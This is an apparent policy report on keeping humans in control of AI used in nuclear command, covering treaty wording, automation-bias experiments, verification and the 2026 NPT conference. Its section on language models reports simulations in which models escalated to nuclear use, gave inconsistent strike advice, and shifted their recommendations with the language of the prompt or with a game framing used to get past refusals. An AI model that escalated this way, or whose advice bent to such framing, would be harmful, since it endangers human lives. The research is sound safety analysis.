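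| System | Control over the decision (2024) | Control and involvement in informing and executing it (2022) | Control and oversight over the systems (resolution 80/23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that classifies missile warnings | Permits it, even if no officer checks the result | Permits it if an officer takes part in each assessment; forbids sending the leader an unchecked result | Unclear, because the text does not mention early warning; if it applies, permits the software under supervision |
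| AI that summarises options for a leader | Permits it | Permits it if a person controls the content; unclear whether reading the summary through is enough | Permits it under supervision; unclear how close |
| AI that replans targets | Permits changes before the leader decides; unclear afterwards, since a new target may amount to a new decision | Forbids automatic changes after the order; unclear for plans drawn up months earlier | Unclear, because the text does not mention strike planning |
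| Perimeter with a crew | Permits it if the crew is free to refuse | Unclear: people decide, but they may have only the sensors' word that a war has begun | Probably permits it; unclear whether a crew cut off from its superiors provides oversight |
| Perimeter without a crew | Forbids it, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Forbids it | Forbids it, unless switching it on counts as control |

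The 2024 wording permits almost everything that armed forces are known to be planning. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning would have complied with it, since a human would have made the decision. Only the 2022 wording clearly covers the warning, but each government can decide which actions are "critical". The General Assembly's wording covers the most equipment but requires the least at any particular step.

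A leader's advance decision to launch under certain conditions is a poor substitute for a person at the end of the chain. A defender of the version without a crew could say that the leader makes this decision by switching the system on, and that British prime ministers do something similar when they write sealed instructions for submarine commanders. But a commander who opens the letter can still ask whether Britain has really been destroyed. If the machine mistakes an earthquake or an accident for a nuclear attack, nobody is there to question it before it launches.

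The scope of a ban on AI also depends on how it defines AI. RSIS uses the term only for systems trained on large datasets, not for those that follow pre-programmed rules. The original Perimeter long predates current AI, so a ban using this narrow definition might not cover the most automated retaliation system known. A rule about what people must do avoids this problem because it applies whatever the software is.

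### Whether approving a machine's advice is control

Suppose an officer sees only a message that an attack is under way, has one minute to confirm it and expects punishment for hesitating. The officer formally makes the decision but has no means of deciding otherwise. Another officer receives the same message along with separate radar data, and has the authority to report a false alarm. A useful test of human control is what would happen if the software were wrong. The second officer might catch the error, as the Americans did in 1979, but the first could only pass it on.

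Diplomats have argued over similar questions about autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support in 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the chair of the talks had introduced as a compromise. Some governments wanted "meaningful human control", which implies that a person analyses and decides continuously. Others thought the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. Even with this compromise, Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already imply such control and judgment, while the United States said they do not. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would apply during design and deployment as well as use.

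Rules for nuclear command would be simpler to negotiate in one respect than rules for autonomous weapons, which range from drones to naval mines, because they would cover only nine governments and a few chains of command. Negotiators could list the steps that need a person, such as confirming an attack or changing a target after the order, instead of agreeing on a general formula for human control.

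A list of steps would still not guarantee that the people at those steps think for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants identified aircraft in pictures as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these, they could change their answer after hearing from an adviser, whose opinion was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

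Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, and those who got none right switched in more than 25%. Because some of the advice was correct, these rates measure reliance rather than error. They suggest that a short introduction to a new system could lead officers to trust it more.

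Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, based on a statistical model that adjusted for skill and background. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

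The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is just as dangerous in a nuclear crisis. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its reading. A warning officer could dismiss a program that correctly reported no attack. In the experiment, cadets and members of the public both failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answer, and many may already have had the right one.

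Neither experiment closely resembles a nuclear command centre. Participants worked alone, nobody's life depended on the answer, and the task took seconds. The experiments also could not test whether people fail to act when software gives no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Nuclear warning software would be right nearly every day just by reporting that nothing was happening, so its operators could spend years getting used to agreeing with it. Commanders could counter this by putting deliberate errors into exercises and recording how often officers catch them. Those records would be better evidence of human control than a rule requiring someone's signature.

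### Language models in simulated crises

Software that summarises options for a leader would probably use a language model, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

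At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering; the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result still matters for nuclear command because a president deciding whether to launch before warheads arrive always has a deadline.

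Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. They put each version to eight models five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

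The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of such games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that was also escalating, whereas the models in the other study answered a single question with five options.

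Such a model's inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use it as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who read one summary could not know that a second run might have advised the opposite. A command that used such software could at least run it several times and show the disagreements.

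*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the question can also change a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on whether to destroy a rival that could not retaliate. When the stronger country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the question kept in English, it recommended launching in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of the language.

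These results cannot show how often a real command system would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and made launching free of risk. Touchent also presented the task as an academic game, because several models refused to discuss a strike when asked directly. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison, and they tested general-purpose models without the documents, instructions and restrictions that an armed force would add. Each result applies only to the version tested. Experiments on chatbots also reveal little about the errors of a program that sorts infrared readings, which is a different kind of software.

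RSIS points out that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command, and that a system that performs well in simulation may struggle in real operations. Better simulations would not solve this problem, because no government has a record of real nuclear missile attacks with which to test its warning software. The experiments also tested people and language models separately, so they cannot show whether an experienced officer would catch a model's bad advice or be persuaded by a confident summary. They do give negotiators a reason to cover the software that informs a decision, since a rule about only the final decision would not address any of the faults they found.

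### Why outsiders cannot check the software

Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port, and inspectors have counted warheads under past treaties. Software is harder to check because it has no visible shape, engineers can replace it overnight, and in this case it runs inside the systems that governments guard most closely. ORF reports that states without nuclear weapons see a danger in the difficulty of verifying how much these systems use AI, since that difficulty itself makes rivals more suspicious of each other.

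Even an inspector with a full copy of the software might not learn much. A program trained on data uses millions or billions of numerical settings, which nobody can read like written rules. Its advice also depends on the instructions it receives. Touchent changed a model's launch rate by 56 percentage points with an instruction about language, so an inspector who approved the model would also have to approve every such instruction. It is no easier to inspect an officer's freedom to reject a warning, which depends on training, workload and what happened to the last person who rejected one.

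Digital fingerprints could solve a small part of the problem. A government would give its rival a short code calculated from the approved software. The code would reveal nothing about the software's contents, but any change to the software would produce a different code. The rival could later ask for a fresh code from the working machine and compare the two. A match would show that the software was unchanged, though not that it was safe. The rival would also have to trust that the machine it was shown was the one connected to the nuclear forces.

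Physical safeguards are easier to demonstrate. A government could let visitors use a training console on which two people must turn keys at the same moment before an order goes out. The visitors would learn that one route for sending orders requires two people, but they could not rule out a hidden route that requires nobody. This limit applies to any inspection short of complete access, which no nuclear-armed state would grant.

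### What governments could offer instead

In his 2025 report on military AI, the UN Secretary-General encouraged states to consider regional and subregional measures for transparency and confidence-building, according to Bruun and colleagues. The table lists five measures that would suit nuclear command.

| Measure | What a government would do | What it would prove | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
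| Published doctrine | List the steps that require a person | What it has told its own officers and citizens | Whether they follow it |
| National safety review | Have independent specialists look for ways its systems could fail, and publish a summary | That somebody outside the programme has looked | Whether it corrected the faults they found |
| Expert exchange | Explain to a rival how a warning reaches the leader, and answer questions | How carefully it has thought about errors | Whether the real system matches the description |
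| Notice of incidents | Report false alarms and faults that could frighten others | That the channel works and that it will admit some embarrassing facts | How many incidents it kept to itself |
| Joint exercise | Practise resolving a false alarm with a rival's officers | That the two sides can reach each other and compare data in time | How its software would behave in a real attack |

Doctrine is the easiest evidence of human control to provide, but it proves the least. A safety review is more useful because it can find faults that the government did not know about. The United States held one from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Reviewers need access to secret information, so other states see only what the government releases. If several nuclear-armed states agreed on the questions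 beforehand, each could carry out a review and publish its date, the reviewers' names and the questions covered. Rivals would still not see the findings, but they would know that each government had examined the same dangers.

Kimball's proposal in Arms Control Today for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" would give expert exchanges a practical subject. Engineers could discuss how to stop a program from passing on a launch order without a person's approval, and what should happen if that block fails. A government that learned a better method from its rival would have good reason to use it.

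Reporting incidents to other states would help most during a crisis. If a software fault sent bombers into the air, a prompt explanation could stop the other side from treating the flight as preparation for war. A 1971 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to report some nuclear accidents. A broader arrangement would need clear triggers, such as any fault that raises the alert level of nuclear forces, because officials left to decide for themselves will tend to wait until they understand what happened. A state could also send a false report to hide real preparations for war, so the recipient would still check its own sensors.

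In late December 1999, Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data together, because both governments feared that computers would misread the date when the year changed to 2000. The arrangement lasted only a few weeks and did not open either side's command software to inspection, but officers from both sides could telephone home about the data they saw. A modern exercise could use invented data in which one side's warning program reports an attack that the other side's sensors do not show. India and Pakistan might gain more from such practice than the larger powers, since they would have less time to find the right person to call.

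Some governments will object to measures that expose them more than others. According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that resolution 80/23 overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. Joint exercises and incident notices would address that concern better than publishing detailed doctrine, because a state can take part without describing how its own system is organised.

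### Whether an uncheckable rule is worth having

A rule on nuclear command would be at least as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is a strong precedent for those who think a rule without inspection is worthless. The convention bans germ weapons but provides no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, yet secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for almost two decades afterwards. Other governments did not know the programme's full extent until scientists defected.

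Supporters of a rule that cannot be verified can argue that governments would have less reason to cheat than Soviet planners did with germ weapons, which they expected to give them a military advantage. A government that already had submarines able to retaliate would gain little by secretly letting software launch its missiles. Secret automation would not deter enemies either, because they would not know about it.

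Perimeter is a partial exception. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so deterrence cannot have been its only purpose. Former officers have said that it also reassured Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. A state with similar fears may want automation whether or not others know of it. Such a state is the most likely to break a rule in secret. Yet the same officers say that the Soviet leadership kept people in the system at the height of the Cold War, when no treaty required it. Governments have their own reasons to stop short of a fully automatic launch, and a rule would add another even if nobody could inspect for compliance.

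States do have an incentive to automate early warning and decision support, because automation there saves time and staff, and it can spread without anyone thinking of it as cheating. A bare promise to keep people involved in "informing" a decision would therefore be worth much less than a promise not to automate the launch itself.

A sponsor could reasonably accept a duty of human control over the launch decision even if compliance can't be checked, because most nuclear-armed states would probably comply anyway. For software used in warning and advice, the duty should come with safety reviews, notices of incidents and exercises that test whether officers catch the software's mistakes. These measures could help a government find dangerous automation in its own systems, though they would not prove compliance to a suspicious rival.

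## Whether existing nuclear agreements help or hinder a new rule

Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and Russia already have a legal duty to guard against accidental nuclear use and to report certain incidents to each other. This is one of several Cold War agreements that a rule about human control could build on. But other parts of the system are in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and in May the parties to the NPT failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document.

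### Agreements on accidents and crises

Washington and Moscow signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* on 30 September 1971. Each side promises to maintain and improve its organisational and technical arrangements to guard against the "accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons" under its control, so the promise covers software as well as locks and staffing. Each side must also immediately notify the other of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if any of these could create a risk of nuclear war.

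Much of the agreement applies to AI without amendment. If faulty software launched a missile without an order, the launch would be accidental or unauthorised. If a hacker fed false data to a warning program, the victim might have to tell the other side. But the agreement does not cover a launch that a president orders because software has wrongly reported an attack, since that launch would be authorised. It also requires each side to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary".

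The two governments could narrow these gaps without a new treaty, because they agreed in 1971 to consult on questions that arose and to discuss amendments. In 1985 they clarified in a short common understanding that the duty to consult covers nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorised groups. A second understanding could add that a software fault is a reportable incident if it raises the alert level of nuclear forces.

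France made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in July 1976 through an exchange of letters, the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). The UN circulated the letters as a Security Council document, which put the agreement on record but gave the Council no role in it. The United Kingdom did the same in 1977.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a further agreement, on the prevention of nuclear war, in June 1973. In the text reproduced in Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*, they promise to refrain from threatening or using force in circumstances that may endanger peace. They must also consult urgently if nuclear conflict seems possible, and either may inform the Security Council of the consultations. These duties apply whatever caused the crisis. But four months after the signing, during the Arab-Israeli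 war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without first consulting Moscow.

| Agreement | Parties | Main duty | Status | Use for AI without amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident measures, 1971 | United States, Russia | Maintain safeguards; report accidents and interference with warning systems | No end date | Covers a launch nobody ordered and hacked warning software, but not bad advice to a leader |
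| Accident measures, 1976 and 1977 | Russia with France and with the United Kingdom | Maintain safeguards; report accidents | No public withdrawal | Covers a launch nobody ordered |
| Prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | United States, Russia | Consult urgently if nuclear conflict threatens | No end date | Covers a crisis that software caused |
| Hotlines | Russia with the United States, France and the United Kingdom; China with the United States; India with Pakistan | Usually none; they provide a connection | Use varies | Suit any message, but rarely oblige anyone to send one |
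| Launch notification, 1988 | United States, Russia | Give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it | Gives warning software fewer surprises to interpret; sets no rule for the software |
| Launch notification, 2009 | China, Russia | Give notice of ballistic missile and space launches | The parties extended it in 2020 for ten years | As above |
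| Missile tests, 2005, and nuclear accidents, 2007 | India, Pakistan | Give notice of ballistic missile tests; report nuclear weapon accidents | The parties renewed the 2007 text in 2012 and 2017; its present status is unclear | Covers some accidents that software caused |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American proposal, which reserved the link for emergencies and deliberately did not list them in advance. A leader could therefore use it to explain a fault in an AI system. However, the Kremlin said in November 2024 that the line was not in use. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

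India and Pakistan also had hotlines when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. Their agreements did not cover the accident because the missile was neither ballistic nor carrying a nuclear weapon.

Launch notices have a similar weakness, since they don't always reach the people watching for missiles. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message never got to the radar crews, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Feeding such notices directly into warning software could prevent some of these false alarms. The United States and China have no launch notification agreement, although China notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific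 in September 2024.

### Human control at the 2026 NPT conference

The NPT contains no rule on how its five nuclear-weapon states command their forces. Those states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to others and, in Article VI, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire such weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. A rule made under the treaty would not bind the four nuclear-armed states outside it.

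The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to decide by consensus. At the 2026 conference in New York, a call for human control stayed in the drafts for about two weeks. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, included it in his first draft on 6 May. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported it, but that several wanted a specific reference to decisions on nuclear use, and several wanted the draft to cover AI in command systems more fully.

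Viet's third draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, he replaced the passage with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The final draft also left out an earlier mention of interference in communications and command and control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

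*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland among the supporters of some version of the passage, although South Korea had abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on resolution 80/23 the previous October. Russia objected that the passage was unnecessary, and an opinion article from InDepthNews (2026) describes Russia as the only state to have opposed the language in earlier drafts. Yet Russia's own report to the conference affirmed that human judgement plays a decisive role, so it objected to a common text rather than to the principle.

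Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. The evidence for this is thin, since all five nuclear-weapon states have made their own statements in favour of human control and only Russia's objection to this passage is on record.

Even after the deletion, Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft to a decision. A main reason, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), was the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the loss of earlier wording about American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. If they had settled the dispute, the conference might have adopted a document that did not mention human control.

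Because of the failure, other states also lost a chance to question the nuclear powers. Under the last drafts, each of the five would have answered questions about its national report at the next review conference, in 2031, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected the questions beforehand. Governments could have asked how each state carries out its promise of human control. The United States tried to save the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected.

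### How disarmament enters texts on nuclear risk

States without nuclear weapons joined the NPT partly in return for Article VI's promise of disarmament. Many of them worry that a text limited to making nuclear weapons safer will replace that promise, so they ask for a clause on disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states then object to the clause, and the risk-reduction measure can fail as a result.

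In 2026 the two sides argued over the word "strategic". Viet's early drafts presented risk reduction as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, but the final one called it "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition, made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, opposed the change. It feared that disarmament would have to wait for "a speculative state of so-called strategic stability". Mexico and Ireland had both sponsored resolution 80/23, so some of the states defending disarmament also cared about AI.

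The bargaining also weakened measures that would have given leaders more time. Elbahtimy notes that the third draft urged the five to agree on measures such as keeping their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert", while the fourth only called on them to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels could do more to protect leaders from hasty decisions based on faulty software than a sentence on human control could.

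A sponsor can reduce this problem by putting human control to a separate vote, as Mexico did in the General Assembly, instead of including it in a package that needs consensus. The proposal will still lose some votes over its disarmament clause, but no single government can then trade the whole subject away for a concession on Iran or Ukraine. The TPNW's parties had an easier task in December 2026 because they all already accepted abolition.

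### Security Council assurances as a model

The Council has twice supported the NPT with promises to states without nuclear weapons. In resolution 255 of June 1968, it recognised that it would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the intention of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to help any victim. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

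On 11 April 1995, six days before a conference opened to decide whether to extend the NPT, the Council adopted resolution 984. It repeated the promise of help and took note of declarations in which each of the five nuclear-weapon states said when it would not use nuclear weapons. China's declaration had no exceptions, but the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state.

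A text on human control that followed this model would be simpler in one respect, because a government that promises to keep people in charge of launches has no need to exempt certain enemies. The Council could also take note of statements by India and Pakistan without giving either a status under the NPT, as long as it referred to states in general.

The political bargain would be harder to repeat. In 1995 the five permanent members wanted the other parties to extend the NPT indefinitely, so they had a reason to offer something. They have no comparable request to make now. A breach of a rule on AI would also be much less visible than the use of a nuclear weapon.

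States without nuclear weapons are still asking for legally binding assurances three decades later, and stronger wording on them was removed from the 2026 draft. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) points out that the United States has not ratified the protocols that would give binding assurances to the African, Central Asian and South Pacific nuclear-weapon-free zones. A sponsor hoping to turn noted declarations on AI into law later might wait as long.

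The promise of immediate Council action has also failed when a permanent member was the aggressor. Russia gave Ukraine similar assurances in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In 2022 Russia invaded, made nuclear threats and vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. A rule on human control should therefore use the Council to record promises without relying on it to enforce them against a permanent member.

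### What ended with New START

New START entered into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them, and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and met in a joint commission to settle complaints.

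Most verification under New START had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. Both said they would respect the treaty's limits, so its expiry mainly removed those limits. According to a working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states now limits the size or deployment of their arsenals. Pugwash (2026), a scientists' disarmament group, places the expiry in a series that includes the end of the treaties on missile defences in 2002 and intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

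No replacement was in force by early December 2026. At the NPT conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's proposal to keep the old limits for another year. The United States wanted talks that included China, but the Chinese delegate replied that China had "no interest" in them. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject.

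There was more contact in the autumn but no new limits. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. No such commitment appeared in published accounts of their joint statement in Shenzhen eight days later, although the governments did announce a dialogue on nuclear risks. The following day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were still no grounds for early talks on nuclear disarmament, according to the state broadcaster RT (2026). If the newspaper report was accurate, the governments found AI easier to discuss than disarmament.

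### The deadlock in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996, and it needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. Otherwise it would seem a natural place to negotiate a rule, because all nine nuclear-armed states are among its 65 members and its standing agenda item on the "prevention of nuclear war, including all related matters" is broad enough to cover AI.

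The longest dispute in the Conference on Disarmament concerns a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan opposes a ban that would leave existing stocks untouched, which it believes would lock in an advantage for India. China and Russia have pressed for talks on weapons in space, and many other members want to begin with nuclear disarmament or with binding assurances that nuclear weapons will not be used against states without them. Governments have often refused to start on one subject unless the Conference also took up another. In 2009 members agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out.

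A proposal on human control would join the same queue, and Russia could block it by repeating that it was unnecessary. The Conference is more useful for making statements, such as India's on human control in February 2026.

The General Assembly can organize technical work without waiting for talks in Geneva. A resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies created a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which will meet from 2027 to 2029. If the experts cannot agree, each may add a separate opinion to the report, so no expert can block it. The subjects suggested for the group include warheads, nuclear materials and delivery systems, but not command software. In July 2026 remarks for the Arms Control Association, Kimball proposed a standing group of experts on that subject. Nuclear-armed states would report to it regularly on their use of AI and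 their safeguards.

### Old wording and lost trust

Later negotiators have been able to reuse wording from the older agreements. The 1988 launch notification agreement, which Russian Life (2009) reproduces, reaffirms the 1971 duties in its preamble. It also contains the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985 and which Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen. The phrase "accidental or unauthorized use" could be just as useful, because Russia has accepted it for more than fifty years and could hardly dismiss it as undefined.

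Cooperation between nuclear powers under existing agreements is harder to carry over to a new rule. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Washington and Moscow worked together for consensus at the 1985 NPT conference, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. In 2026 the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty cooperated mainly to remove commitments on disarmament. Before the 2026 conference, diplomats told Liang and Flatoff that the five had met in Casablanca but were unlikely to issue even a joint statement (*Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, 2026).

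Those who think trust must come first can argue that without limits or data, each side will plan for the worst. Military planners who expect a larger surprise attack may want faster warning and more automation. Fewer American and Russian officers also know one another now that inspections have ended. Kimball would start to repair this by freezing the five states' strategic launchers at their present numbers, which he thinks would improve the conditions for talks on AI. Satellites and other national intelligence could check the freeze.

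The history does not support making arms limits a condition for a promise about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war before they had any treaty limiting their strategic weapons. New START's inspectors never examined command software, so the treaty's expiry took away no direct evidence of human control. The loss of trust is a bigger obstacle to safety exchanges and joint exercises than to such a promise, because officers would have to discuss weaknesses in their own systems.

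The United States and Russia could therefore begin with an understanding on AI under the 1971 agreement, and other pairs of states could exchange letters. They would not have to settle their differences over the NPT first. When France exchanged letters with Moscow in 1976, it had not joined the treaty and was not taking its seat at the Geneva disarmament talks.

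## Whether non-binding statements change what nuclear-armed states do

Almost everything governments have said since 2022 about AI and human control over nuclear weapons is not legally binding, unlike the 1971 Soviet-American agreement on accidental nuclear war, which is a treaty and would be unlawful to break. Those statements could still matter if they gradually became customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Even without becoming law, they might influence what defence ministries write into doctrine, buy and forbid.

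Lawyers call the belief that a practice is legally required *opinio juris*. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports "builds state practice and opinio juris". The accepted method for identifying customary law gives this claim only limited support.

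### How unwritten law forms

The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, explained how to identify customary international law in sixteen conclusions with commentaries. Under these conclusions, anyone who asserts a customary rule has to show a general practice and, separately, that states accept the practice as law. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) reproduces the conclusions and brings them to governments' attention.

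Practice can consist of words, acts or deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. The Commission notes that custom has sometimes developed quickly in space law, though it says there is no such thing as "instant custom". The second element rules out habits and courtesies. Governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, for example, but none believes the law requires it.

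Several parts of the NYU Center's argument fail this test. The Secretary-General's reports are not state practice, and the work of international organisations counts only in certain cases. Delegates' speeches can count, but they are good evidence of legal belief only if the delegates talk about law. According to Bruun and colleagues, Secretary-General António Guterres used his 2025 report on military AI to urge the nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use. He was asking for a commitment rather than reminding them of a legal duty.

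There is also a dispute about whose practice matters. The Commission says anyone identifying a rule must look at the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, published in TWAILR, a journal of Third World approaches to international law, reports B. S. Chimni's criticism that rich countries use the idea to describe themselves as specially affected and discount everyone else. The Commission says the term does not refer to power. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries tested nuclear weapons, could reasonably say that nuclear command affects them too.

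Only the nine nuclear-armed states can follow or break a rule on nuclear command. The International Law Commission allows that the practice of a few states might be enough to create a customary rule if other states generally accept it as law. In principle, then, the nine could supply the practice while most other states supply much of the legal belief. Secrecy makes this harder because the Commission treats a state's silence as acceptance only if that state knew what others were doing, so nobody can infer consent from a lack of protest about secret software.

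### What the Court decided in 1996

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges had to decide whether customary international law already forbade it. States that thought so pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that the Assembly had declared such use illegal in a series of resolutions beginning in 1961.

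The Court accepted neither as proof. Some governments had told it that they had refrained from using nuclear weapons only because no situation had justified it, and that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence. Because states were "profoundly divided" over what fifty years of non-use meant, the Court could not find that it reflected a shared legal belief.

The Court said that a non-binding resolution can sometimes be evidence of a rule, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and that a series of resolutions may show legal opinion developing. But the Assembly had adopted several of these resolutions with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions". The Court concluded that they clearly showed deep concern but did not establish that states regarded nuclear use as illegal.

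In the 1961 text, the Assembly had reasoned from older, general rules of war to the conclusion that using nuclear weapons was unlawful. The Court observed that if a specific rule against nuclear weapons had existed, the Assembly could have cited it. The Court also saw a tension between the majority's emerging legal belief and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

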